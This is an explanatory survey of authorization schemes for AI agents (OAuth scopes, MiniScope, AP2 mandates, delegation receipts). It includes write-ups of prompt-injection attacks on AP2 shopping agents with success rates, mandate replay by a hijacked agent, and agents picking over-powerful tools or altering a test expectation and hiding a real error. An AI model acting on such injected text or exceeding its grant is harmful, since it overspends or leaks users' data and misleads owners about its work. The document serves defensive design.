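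Scopes can also accumulate during a job. Suppose the agent starts at 09:05 with `files:read`. At 10:00 it tries to edit a test, and the server refuses and returns the name of the missing scope, `files:write`. The agent's software should then request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. This request is based on the operation the agent just attempted, whether or not the task called for it. Once Ana approves, the agent can write to any file that scope covers until the token expires. The first request can also be too broad. If a server doesn't specify which scope an operation needs, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but the server determines its contents.

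The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* points out that an MCP deployment may involve several tool servers and authorization servers, with other services behind them. Since the tool server can't forward the agent's token, it needs another credential for Ana's code host. If that credential covers all her repositories, her limits hold only if the tool server applies them correctly.

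The next version may change some of this. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, November 2026) announces a plan for two releases a year.

### Proposed standards for agents

Standards written specifically for agents are at an early stage. An Internet-Draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies such as Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of how existing standards fit together rather than a new protocol. Internet-Drafts are working papers for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lapse after six months unless renewed, and the June 2026 version of this one was due to expire on 3 December. In AIMS, short-lived credentials identify the agent and OAuth supplies its permissions.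 AIMS also uses two protocols from the OpenID Foundation, one for getting the user's approval on another device and the other for notifying services that access has ended. Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. The one by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth to agents that deal with people by phone or text message, where no browser can show a consent page. The other, by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is a separate protocol in which agents sign requests with their own keys. Both began as individual drafts, and neither is an IETF standard.

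### From a sentence to a set of permissions

To use any of these formats, somebody must already know which permissions to write down. Ana's instruction, "repair the failing billing tests", states a goal, but the verifier receives single operations, such as a request to open `src/common/money.py`. Whether the repair needs that file depends on how the billing code works, which the instruction doesn't describe.

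*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* separates task scoping, which specifies the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping, which covers what it may use for them. It proposes translating a user's instructions into a structured permission language that people can review. The AIMS draft does not cover this translation, and the agent is expected to plan it before requesting access.

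Some tasks can't fit any fixed permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", where the permitted amount depends on a balance that nobody has looked up yet. Its proposed system treats the user's task as the authorization. A service would allow the operations needed to carry out the task faithfully, and no permission would remain afterwards. This suits a bank transfer, where the task implies a definite series of steps. A repair is more open-ended, because neither Ana nor the agent knows at nine o'clock which lines are wrong.

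When a task is translated into permissions, the grant can include permissions the job doesn't need, omit ones it does, or both. If N is the set of permissions needed and G is the set granted, the excess is G \ N and the shortfall is N \ G. For example, if Ana's software let the agent write anywhere in `tests/` but not read `src/common`, the agent could damage the payroll tests and still be unable to finish the billing repair. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models made both errors, omitting permissions the work required while granting unused or sensitive ones. Telling such a model to be stricter would reduce the excess but probably increase the shortfall.

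People notice missing permissions sooner than excess ones, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, and agents use the excess ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

### Matching scopes to the task with a language model

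El Helou and colleagues at Cisco give the authorization server access to the task. In their example, a user asks an agent to list the search services in a cloud account. The agent requests permission to do that and to list the account's subscriptions. An ordinary authorization server would grant both, because its fixed rules allow this agent to use both tools.

In this design, a trusted program between the user and the agent keeps the user's original words and attaches them to each of the agent's token requests, so the agent can't reword the task to suit its request. A language model at the authorization server then decides whether the task needs each requested tool.

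To test this, they built a dataset named ASTRA from 12 public MCP servers with 352 tools in total. They asked GPT-4o to write three tasks for each set of one, two or three tools without naming the tools directly. They then paired tasks with correct and incorrect tools. Four in five incorrect tools came from the same server as the correct one, which made them harder to reject.

They compared two methods. The first had GPT-4o describe an ideal tool for the task, then used another model to find the real tool whose description was most similar. It almost never approved a wrong tool, but it refused 45% of the right ones, even for tasks that needed only one. The second method simply asked GPT-4o whether the requested tool suited the task, and did much better:

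| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools refused | Unneeded tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1% | about 7% |
| 2 | 86% | 18% | about 10% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% | about 13% |

The last column follows from the published precision and recall, which together imply about as many wrong requests as right ones. Both errors grow with the number of tools, but shortfall grows far faster. Shortfall also accumulates, since an agent that lacks one of three necessary tools usually can't finish. If the model approves each needed tool with probability 0.57, independently of the others, it approves all three in 0.57³, or 19%, of tasks. The other 81% would come up short, which is close to the measured 78% for three-tool tasks.

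The wording of the task made a large difference. On tasks from Toucan, an existing public dataset, the same method refused only 14% of the needed tools when a task required three. El Helou and colleagues explain that many Toucan tasks read like a list of actions, each clearly matching a tool. An owner can make matching easier by naming the actions, as in "Read the billing code, correct the billing tests and run them" rather than "get billing green again".

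GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current model would probably be more accurate. But the wrong requests were random, whereas an attacker would pick tools that sound plausible for the task. Even a perfect matcher of this kind would leave most of Ana's grant unspecified, because it decides whether the agent may use a file-editing tool but not which files the tool may edit.

### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

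In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent first writes a plan as a list of calls to particular services. An ordinary program then calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits those calls, so a prompt injection can change the plan but not how the scopes are calculated.

The calculation is harder than it looks because one call may be possible under several scopes. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 available methods. Suppose Ana's agent needs to read a file and list recent test runs, and her code host offers three scopes:

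| Scope | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `contents` | Read a file; download an archive; read the history | 3 |
| `runs` | List test runs; download logs; read run settings | 3 |
| `review` | Read a file; list test runs; read comments; list reviewers | 4 |

MiniScope counts the methods a scope allows and treats that number as its cost. If it took the narrowest scope for each call separately, it would choose `contents` and `runs`, which together allow six methods. The `review` scope covers both calls and allows only four. To find such solutions, MiniScope sets x_v to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 if it doesn't, and then solves

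minimize Σ cost(v) · x_v, subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 for every call in the plan,

where the second sum runs over the scopes that permit that call. In the example, the file needs `contents` or `review`, the test runs need `runs` or `review`, and the cheapest choice that meets both conditions is `review` alone. For a later plan, MiniScope keeps the scopes the user has already granted and looks for the smallest addition.

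MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any new scopes, either once, for the session or permanently. The agent receives only a session token. MiniScope keeps the real credentials, checks each call against the approved scopes, and forwards permitted calls to the service. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox, and the user can see that a reply shouldn't need it.

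Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. For comparison, they gave language models the same plans and tables of scopes and asked for the smallest sufficient set. Three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached MiniScope's optimum in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. Jobs across several applications took 5.2 seconds on average with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

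The commercial models usually erred by choosing too many scopes. They rarely chose too few, except for two Outlook services with confusing scope names. For jobs across several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed 1.47 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many. El Helou and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their set-up was different. Their model had only a description of the task and often failed to see that a tool was necessary. The models in the MiniScope test already had the list of calls and only had to find scopes to cover it, so choosing broad scopes was the easy way to make sure every call was covered.

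People make the same choice when they configure products. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions for reading mail but requested permission to change and delete it. Its scopes allowed 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough.

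### When there is more than one smallest set

Both of MiniScope's comparisons use its definition of "smallest", which treats every method as equally sensitive, so deleting a mailbox counts as much as listing its labels. In the example above, `review` is the smaller choice because it allows four methods, while the other two scopes together allow six. But Ana might prefer those two if the comments discuss a customer's unpaid bills and the history and logs are harmless. A model that chose them would count as over-permissive in the test.

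*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in the scopes Google publishes for 517 of its programming interfaces. Two permissions can each be enough for a task, with nothing narrower available, yet each allows something the other doesn't. The paper criticizes MiniScope for settling such cases with its cost formula without discussing whether the best answer is unique. Microsoft publishes sensitivity ratings for its own permissions, but the paper gives a pair that share a rating. So even with a fixed plan, software can narrow the options to a few, but the owner may still have to say which kind of access worries her more.

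Counting methods also hides differences between files. MiniScope treats two scopes as equivalent if they allow the same methods, even on different resources, so it would not distinguish a scope for editing `tests/billing` from one for editing `deploy`. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a future version could inspect the details of each planned call, for example to let an agent message one Slack user instead of a whole workspace. A system named Progent does something similar by applying generated rules to the arguments of tool calls. Zhu and colleagues chose broader scopes because they expected people to stop reading more detailed requests.

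In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user on between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One simulated user, a language model instructed to be security-conscious, had to answer four times as many prompts when the system asked about every method separately. Because the users were simulated, the figures show how often MiniScope would interrupt someone, but not whether a tired person would spot the request for full mailbox access.

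*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) instead trains a model to set narrower limits when it hands work to other agents. In one case, a lead agent judging a disputed land boundary gave the satellite images, survey data and legal documents to three different helpers. The trained model gave each helper a narrower set of tools and folders than the original model did, and the helpers still finished the job. This is a single illustrative case, but the trained model limits folders as well as tools, which neither MiniScope nor the Cisco matcher does. For Ana, such a model could draft the paths in her `authorization_details`, but the code host would still have to enforce them.

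## Payment mandates signed by the user: the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, lets AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. With OAuth, a server signs a permission after the owner clicks a button, whereas AP2 is meant to produce signed evidence of what the owner approved. A grant in AP2 is called a mandate. A shop that receives an order from an agent can check the mandate instead of relying on the agent's account of what the customer wants.

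The latest version described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is 0.2, from April 2026, which added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. At the same time, Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the transfer of AP2 to the industry association that develops passkeys, a replacement for passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned AP2 to its payments working group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. The group will review and develop it along with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, so AP2 is a contribution to a future standard and not yet a standard itself. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how a user's consent is expressed and passed on, while Verifiable Intent covers how to prove that consent later.

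### Approval first, proof later

AP2's *Agent Authorization* divides the process into two stages. The first, mandate delegation, takes place while the user is present:

1. The agent drafts the terms it wants the user to authorize.
2. A separate screen, the Trusted Surface, shows the user these terms.
3. If the user agrees, the Trusted Surface creates a signed mandate.
4. The agent stores the mandate.

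The second stage, action authorization, begins when the agent wants to use it:

1. A verifier, such as a shop, asks for proof that the user authorized the action.
2. The agent presents a suitable mandate. If the mandate isn't yet tied to one transaction, the agent signs a statement that ties it to this one.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and whether the terms allow the action.
4. It returns a signed receipt that records its decision.

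A purchase needs two kinds of mandate. The merchant checks a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment, before releasing a payment token. The merchant's payment processor then confirms that the token belongs to this order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all these checks, even if a merchant uses a language model to talk to the agent.

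Users who are present at checkout approve a closed mandate, which covers one exact transaction. Users who want the agent to buy something later approve an open mandate, which contains constraints and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it writes a closed mandate, signs it with the matching private key and sends both mandates to the verifier. This signature is the proof of possession, so a thief who copies the open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

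Ana's grant corresponds to an open mandate, while a gittuf approval is closer to a closed one.

### What the user sees before signing

The Trusted Surface must not use a language model to communicate or to process anything. It could be a wallet, a web browser or a deterministic part of the agent's own app. AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent can still draft bad terms, but it can't change how the Trusted Surface displays them or give consent for the user.

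The confirmation screen has to show the same terms that the user signs. In one of AP2's examples, an agent asks a wallet to approve the purchase of a rabbit for $150. The request has one object with the text for the confirmation screen, including the merchant's name and the price, and another with the mandates. If the wallet displayed the text and signed the mandates without comparing them, the agent could show $150 and obtain a signature for $1,500.

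*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the threats to version 0.2. It also describes a hijacked consent screen, where the user approves a decoy while a different mandate is signed.

Even an accurate screen can mislead the user. In one of their demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent has a helper that should warn the user if the proposed terms are broader than the request, but a software update has weakened its instructions. The seller claims in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom", and its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The agent copies these terms into an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on the recipient. The screen shows the limit and the lack of restriction, but presents them as a normal part of checkout.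 The user approves, and the seller charges $80 for the same camera.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen display the exact maximum, state clearly if the money may go to anyone, and reject any limit higher than the one the user set. To make that comparison, the Trusted Surface needs a record of the user's limit that the agent can't edit, so ideally the user types the number into it directly. For Ana's grant, the screen could list the files that each pattern currently matches. She might overlook a missing word in `tests/**`, but she would probably notice the payroll tests in a list.

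### Whose key signs the mandate

A verifier needs a reason to connect the key that signed a mandate with the user's consent. AP2 defines two ways to do this and mentions a third in a note:

| Route | Whose key signs | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| User credential | The user's, held by a wallet or other Trusted Surface | The outside issuer of the credential |
| Trusted agent provider | The operator's | The operator of each agent it deals with |
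| Directly trusted user key | The user's, such as a passkey or a key in secure hardware | Its own record of the user's key, and the user's device |

A user credential might be a digital payment card, issued by a bank, that contains the user's public key. The shop checks the bank's signature on the card, then uses the key to check the user's signature on the mandate. The shop relies on the bank's checks of its customer to link the key to a real person, and on the bank to ensure that the wallet signs only after obtaining consent. In AP2's example, the wallet reveals the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier, so the shop can accept the bank's assurance without learning the customer's name. The same credential works with many agents, and the shop doesn't need an arrangement with each agent's operator.

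If the shop trusts the agent's operator instead, the user signs nothing. The operator's app obtains the user's consent, and its server signs the mandate. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which specifies how to carry mandates in the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, says that the business "trusts the platform's signature implies user consent". This is easier to set up because the user needs no credential, but a dishonest operator could create a mandate for any of its users. AP2 requires operators to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, since a hijacked agent could otherwise approve its own requests. An auditor who later examines such a mandate learns that the operator vouched for Ana's consent, which is roughly what an OAuth token shows.

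The directly trusted key would suit Ana best. Her code host could record her public key in her existing account, so neither a bank nor the agent's operator would have to vouch for her. The host would have to check that the key was hers when she registered it, and stop a stranger from replacing it by resetting her password. Her signature still wouldn't prove what her screen displayed. AP2 leaves the details of this option for the future.

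### A pair of sneakers within an hour

In AP2's main worked example, an agent may buy one pair of gold limited-edition sneakers in women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200. Shortened, the open Checkout Mandate reads:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957,
  "cnf": { "jwk": "AGENT_PUBLIC_KEY" },
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
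      "allowed": [{ "...": "a5UMAdxC..." }] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{ "quantity": 1,
                  "acceptable_items": [{ "...": "y3aocAD2..." }] }] }
  ]
}
```

The `vct` field gives the type of mandate, and `cnf` contains the agent's public key. The two times make the mandate valid for one hour, from 02:12:37 to 03:12:37 UTC on 28 April 2026. An open Payment Mandate with the same times limits the price to 20,000 cents and the recipient to the same shop. The key that signs both mandates is labelled `agent-provider-key-1`, so the example uses the trusted-provider route and contains no signature from the user.

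The strings that begin `a5UM` and `y3ao` stand for the shop and the sneakers. They are part of a technique called selective disclosure, which lets the agent prove one part of a signed document without revealing the rest. For each value that the agent may later hide, the software adds a random string, called a salt, and computes

digest = H(salt, value),

where H is a hash function. The signature covers the digest. To reveal the value, the agent sends the value and its salt, and the verifier computes the digest again. The salt prevents guessing, since a shop could otherwise hash every product in its catalog and look for a match. Suppose the user had also accepted a silver pair. The agent could leave that entry hidden when it bought the gold one, and the shop wouldn't learn that its customer had a second choice.

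The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs a checkout document with the item and price. The agent signs a closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the open mandates were created and a closed Checkout Mandate six seconds later. Hashes link all these documents:

- Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can use the payment for another order.
- Each closed mandate contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can attach it to a more generous one.
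- The open Payment Mandate contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so the agent can't spend the money on something that a different mandate allows.

The closed mandates also name their intended verifier and include a nonce, a value meant for one use only.

The shop checks that the order contains one pair of the permitted sneakers and that its name is on the list. The credential provider checks that $199 is within the limit and that the recipient is allowed. Both verify the chain of signatures and confirm that any value fixed in an open mandate is unchanged in the closed one.

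If a verifier doesn't recognize a constraint, it must treat that constraint as failed. Suppose the user's software added a rule that the sneakers must contain recycled material. A shop that doesn't recognize this rule returns the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact order. If the shop ignored the rule, the agent would have more freedom than the user had granted. An unknown caveat in a macaroon also counts as failed.

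A verifier can also recognize a constraint but misread it. AP2 defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but its short example for that constraint gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read a limit in cents as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended maximum.

An hour is short enough to limit the damage from a forgotten mandate, and AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish. AP2's support for early cancellation is less developed. The agent's software should let users manage their active mandates, but AP2's verification rules don't require shops and credential providers to check whether a mandate has been cancelled.

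### Using the same mandate twice

AP2 forbids an agent that has just bought the sneakers from ordering a second pair with the same open mandate. The agent may present the mandate again only if it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. But the agent itself must follow this rule, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

If the agent breaks the rule, every signature on the second order is still valid. The order contains one pair, from the right shop, for $199, and the hour isn't over. The user pays $398 in total under a mandate with a $200 limit. The limit applies to each payment separately, so k such orders can cost up to k × $200.

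A verifier can detect the second order only if it has a record of the first. The sneaker shop could record each open mandate it accepts and keep the record until the mandate expires. It should identify each mandate by its signed part, since the agent can reveal different details each time. But if the user had allowed two shops, the agent could place one order with each, and neither shop would see a repeat.

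The credential provider would see both payments if the agent used the same wallet. However, the sneaker mandate doesn't restrict which card the agent uses, so the agent could split the orders between two wallets. A card network might still notice the overlap if both wallets forwarded the mandates to it. Under AP2, credential providers, networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates. A company that keeps no record of earlier mandates can therefore follow the specification and still accept the second order.

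AP2's main protection is on the agent's side. It suggests keeping the agent's private key in a deterministic program that checks each closed mandate before signing it and stores the receipts where the language model can't alter them. This protects against prompt injection, because the model can request a second signature but can't produce one itself. An operator could still get around the protection by writing a dishonest signing program.

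Aviv and colleagues rated the severity of mandate replay at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can use one mandate at once. Both scores assume no added defenses and are below 7.0, where the paper's "high" category begins.

AP2 has constraints on frequency and total budget for repeat purchases. The verifier has to add up earlier payments to enforce a budget, so two credential providers would need a shared record like the one Zhou and Zhang recommend.

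### Ana's grant as a new mandate type

AP2 allows others to define new types of mandate and constraint. A new constraint needs a unique name, a schema that includes which fields the agent may hide, and an algorithm for evaluating it. Ana's code host could define one for files. Her open mandate would then read:

```json
{
  "vct": "example.codehost.mandate.files.open.1",
  "task": "Repair the failing billing tests",
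  "cnf": { "jwk": "AGENT_PUBLIC_KEY" },
  "exp": 1796644800,
  "constraints": [{
    "type": "example.codehost.file_access",
    "repository": "ana/shop",
    "not_before": 1796634000,
    "read": ["src/billing/**", "tests/billing/**"],
    "write": ["tests/billing/**"],
    "run": ["pytest tests/billing"],
    "network": "none",
    "reuse": "until_expiry"
  }]
}
```

To change a test, the agent would sign a closed mandate for that one edit:

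```json
{
  "vct": "example.codehost.mandate.files.1",
  "task": "Repair the failing billing tests",
  "repository": "ana/shop",
  "operation": "write",
  "path": "tests/billing/test_invoice.py",
  "old_hash": "HASH_OF_CURRENT_FILE",
  "new_hash": "HASH_OF_REPAIRED_FILE"
}
```

After checking the signatures, the verifier would evaluate the constraint as follows:

1. Refuse the request if the time is before `not_before` or has reached `exp`, or if the repository is a different one.
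2. Find the actual file that the path leads to, following any links, and refuse if it lies outside the repository.
3. For a read, require the file to match a `read` pattern.
4. For a write, require the file to match a `write` pattern, its present contents to match `old_hash` and the new contents to match `new_hash`.
5. For a command, require exactly the text in `run`. Start it in a sandbox that lets the tests read only the two folders and necessary system files, write only to a temporary folder, and make no network connections.
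6. Refuse everything else, including deleting and renaming files.

The verifier should then act on the same file that it checked.

The `reuse` field exists because a repair takes many steps. AP2 bans presenting a payment or checkout mandate twice. If the host copied that rule, the agent would have to stop after reading one file. Repeating a read does little harm, but replaying an old write could undo a later correction. The `old_hash` field prevents this unless the file has returned to exactly its earlier state.

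None of the fields in the constraint should allow selective disclosure. The agent can safely hide an entry in a list of permitted folders, because it can then do less. But if it could hide `"network": "none"`, the verifier wouldn't know that network access is banned.

| Field | In Ana's mandate |
|---|---|
| Owner | Her signature, if the host trusts her key directly or through a credential |
| Agent | Its public key, with a fresh signature for each operation |
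| Operations | Read, write and one command, as the host defines them |
| File set | Separate path patterns for reading and writing |
| Task | A description, which the verifier can only compare with the agent's copy |
| Time window | Start and end |
| Onward delegation | No method in version 0.2, but the agent could sign requests for another program |

AP2 requires the closed mandate to repeat any value that the open mandate fixes, so the agent must copy Ana's task description into every request. The copied description proves no more about the agent's work than AIP's purpose field does. Any verifier without the host's algorithm must refuse her mandate under the rule on unknown constraints.

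### What a purchase has and a file repair lacks

In a purchase, the merchant and the credential provider are often different companies that keep separate records. A hacked merchant can accept a forged order, but it still needs the credential provider to release the money. Ana's code host, by contrast, both stores the files and checks the mandate, so a single fault there exposes the files.

The merchant also signs an exact offer before the agent closes the mandate, so the user's constraints and the agent's choice can both be compared with a document that neither the user nor the agent wrote. A repair has no such document, because the agent writes the change and then requests permission to save it.

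Ana can add a second check for writes. Her company's test server could verify the mandates and compare the hashes before it runs the new code, much as it could with gittuf. It can't check reads this way, because the repository doesn't record them.

Limits and remedies are also simpler for payments than for file access. A $200 cap sets the most a user can lose on one payment, but a folder name doesn't indicate how much harm a leak from that folder would do. Card networks have procedures for disputed purchases, and AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in them. Ana would have a signed record of the agent's edits, but there would be no equivalent body to decide whether they were a proper repair, and she couldn't get a refund for a leaked file.

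### Attacks that leave every signature valid

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, attacked AP2 shopping agents through text in product listings. They tried three kinds of attack on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

| Effect on the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Looks up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Builds a cart that differs from what the user was shown | 56% |
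| Chooses a more expensive product because of a factual claim | 73.3% |

The first attack succeeds before any mandate is involved. The agent gives the wallet a user's email address and asks for payment methods before there is a cart to sign for, so a constraint that the verifier checks at checkout comes too late to prevent the attack.

The last attack is harder to recognize because the seller gives no instruction. A sentence about stock or how two products are related is enough to make the agent prefer the more expensive one. The cart matches the listing, and the seller's text might be true. This attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other companies. Models can therefore resist it, but a model's price and general ability didn't predict whether it would.

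Constraints could at least limit the cost of a poor choice. AP2's sample agent for users who are absent sets a price range and a list of recipients, but its sample for users who are present sets no constraints. A user who is present approves the exact cart, so the user's reading of the screen is the only protection against a poor choice.

Louck and colleagues built a defense that ties each lookup of payment methods to the session that requested it and compares each item in the cart with the listing. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. It can't identify a misleading fact, so it prompts the user to confirm spending that the mandate didn't clearly authorize. Setting a budget in advance avoids these prompts.

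A false factual claim could also mislead Ana's agent. Suppose the billing code contains an incorrect comment that the sales tax rate rose to 21% in October. The agent may change the expected value in a test to match and hide a real error, even though every edit has a valid closed mandate.

The broader analysis by Aviv and colleagues lists 48 threats and rates eight high in at least one type of deployment. One is a downgrade, where a mismatch or a look-alike extension makes the two sides silently drop AP2 and continue without its checks. UCP forbids a return to ordinary checkout once both sides have agreed to use mandates, but that rule doesn't help if an attacker prevents the agreement. Ana's host would have a similar gap if it accepted mandates but also let the agent log in with her password.

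### Evidence of use

In a study published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers. According to its FAQ, AP2 will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to agents.

Agents are already buying things. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200, and that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. Neither example is evidence that AP2 was involved.

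EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV specifications for payment cards, has also released a draft of its own framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorized the agent to do.

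## Signed and logged task grants: the Delegation Receipt Protocol

The Delegation Receipt Protocol (DRP) is a proposed format for almost exactly the kind of document Ana needs. Before an agent starts work, its user signs a receipt listing the permitted actions, the prohibitions and a time window, and a tamper-evident log records the receipt. The receipt also contains a hash of the operator's standing instructions to the agent. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, argues that OAuth and similar standards control which services an agent may call, but rely on the operator to pass on the user's wishes faithfully. DRP is meant to expose an operator that changes its instructions after the user has signed.

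Nelson submitted the protocol as an individual Internet-Draft, and no IETF working group has adopted it so far. Version 10 dates from 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December, and Nelson had not renewed it by early December. The IETF's *References to draft-nelson-agent-delegation-receipts* lists nine other drafts that cite it, all as background. In a May message titled *Individual Submission* (2026), Nelson asked an IETF group that works on tamper-evident logs for feedback.

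Nelson also has a commercial interest, as the founder of Authproof, which offers DRP as a hosted service. In a product listing copied in hunted.space's *Authproof*, Nelson describes building it in three weeks. The draft lists one implementation, an early Authproof prototype that passes 1,305 tests. However, the draft contains conflicting rules in several places that affect Ana, and the tests can't settle which rule is right.

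### Ana's grant as a receipt

The draft has nine required fields. Ana's receipt also includes two optional ones, `operatorInstructions` and `revocationRequired`:

```json
{
  "receiptId": "rec_HASH_OF_BODY",
  "schemaVersion": "1.0",
  "scope": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "allowedActions": [
      { "operation": "read", "resource": "src/billing/*" },
      { "operation": "read", "resource": "tests/billing/*" },
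      { "operation": "write", "resource": "tests/billing/*" },
      { "operation": "execute", "resource": "pytest tests/billing" }
    ],
    "deniedActions": [
      { "operation": "delete", "resource": "*" }
    ],
    "executes": ["sha256:HASH_OF_PROGRAM_GRAPH"]
  },
  "boundaries": ["deny:delete:*", "deny:delegate:*"],
  "timeWindow": {
    "notBefore": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z",
    "notAfter": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z"
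  },
  "operatorInstructionsHash": "sha256:HASH_OF_INSTRUCTIONS",
  "operatorInstructions": "Repair the failing billing tests. Keep every check.",
  "revocationRequired": true,
  "publicKey": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "ANA_PUBLIC_KEY" },
  "canonicalPayload": "ENCODED_COPY_OF_THE_FIELDS_ABOVE",
  "signature": "ANA_SIGNATURE"
}
```

None of the receipt's required fields identifies the agent, so any agent that obtains a copy can present it, as with a bearer token. Ana could put the agent's name in an optional `metadata` field, but verifiers must ignore metadata they don't recognize.

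DRP blocks any action that the receipt doesn't list, so Ana bans network access by leaving it out. She can't be as sure which files the receipt covers, because the draft allows `*` in a resource name but doesn't define whether it reaches into subfolders. Resource names are more restricted in the `boundaries` field, which holds prohibitions that the operator may not override. They can contain only letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and slashes there, so Ana can't name `deploy/keys.env`, which contains a dot. She could write `deny:read:deploy`, but the draft doesn't define whether that covers the files inside the folder.

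### One exact spelling for the signature

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, while JSON lets a program write the same content in many ways. These two lines describe the same time window:

```
{"notBefore": "2026-12-07T09:00:00Z", "notAfter": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z"}
{"notAfter":"2026-12-07T12:00:00Z","notBefore":"2026-12-07T09:00:00Z"}
```

Any program that reads these lines gets the same two times, but their hashes differ. If Ana's software signed the first version and a database later stored it as the second, the signature check would fail even though nobody had changed the grant.

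A canonical form prevents this by giving everyone the same way to write the same data. In DRP, software sorts the keys alphabetically and removes spaces between items, which produces the second line. It also follows fixed rules for decimal numbers and for accented letters, which computers can store in more than one way. Lists keep their original order, so swapping two entries in `allowedActions` invalidates the signature even though the permissions stay the same.

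The receipt carries this canonical text in its `canonicalPayload` field and repeats the same terms in its ordinary fields. This duplication creates a security hole in the draft's detailed algorithm, which checks the signature against `canonicalPayload` but reads the deadline from the ordinary `timeWindow` field. Someone could change the deadline in `timeWindow` from 12:00 to 18:00, and the signature would still verify. A safe verifier has to take every term from the signed payload, or rebuild the canonical text from the ordinary fields before checking the signature, as a shorter outline in the same draft does.

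The draft also defines the receipt's identifier as a hash of text that includes the payload, but the payload includes the identifier, so software can't compute either one first. A programmer can get around this by hashing only Ana's terms, adding the identifier and then signing. But another programmer might choose a different workaround and get a different identifier for the same grant.

### Signing, logging and trusted time

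Issuing the receipt takes six steps:

1. The operator shows Ana its instructions to the agent, along with the proposed permissions, prohibitions and time window.
2. Ana reviews them.
3. She signs the canonical text with her private key.
4. Her software submits the signed receipt to the log.
5. The log adds a trusted timestamp and returns proof that it has recorded the receipt.
6. The agent may start once it has confirmed that proof.

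DRP exists because Ana may not be able to trust the operator, but the operator controls what she sees in the first step. The draft recommends that she keep her key in secure hardware, which protects it from theft. However, DRP has no equivalent of AP2's separate confirmation screen to ensure that she signs the terms she sees.

The timestamp comes from a time-stamp authority, a service that receives a hash and signs it together with the current time. The operator therefore can't create a receipt after an accident and backdate it. If the authority or the log is unavailable, the agent must not act, so an outage at nine o'clock would use up part of Ana's three hours.

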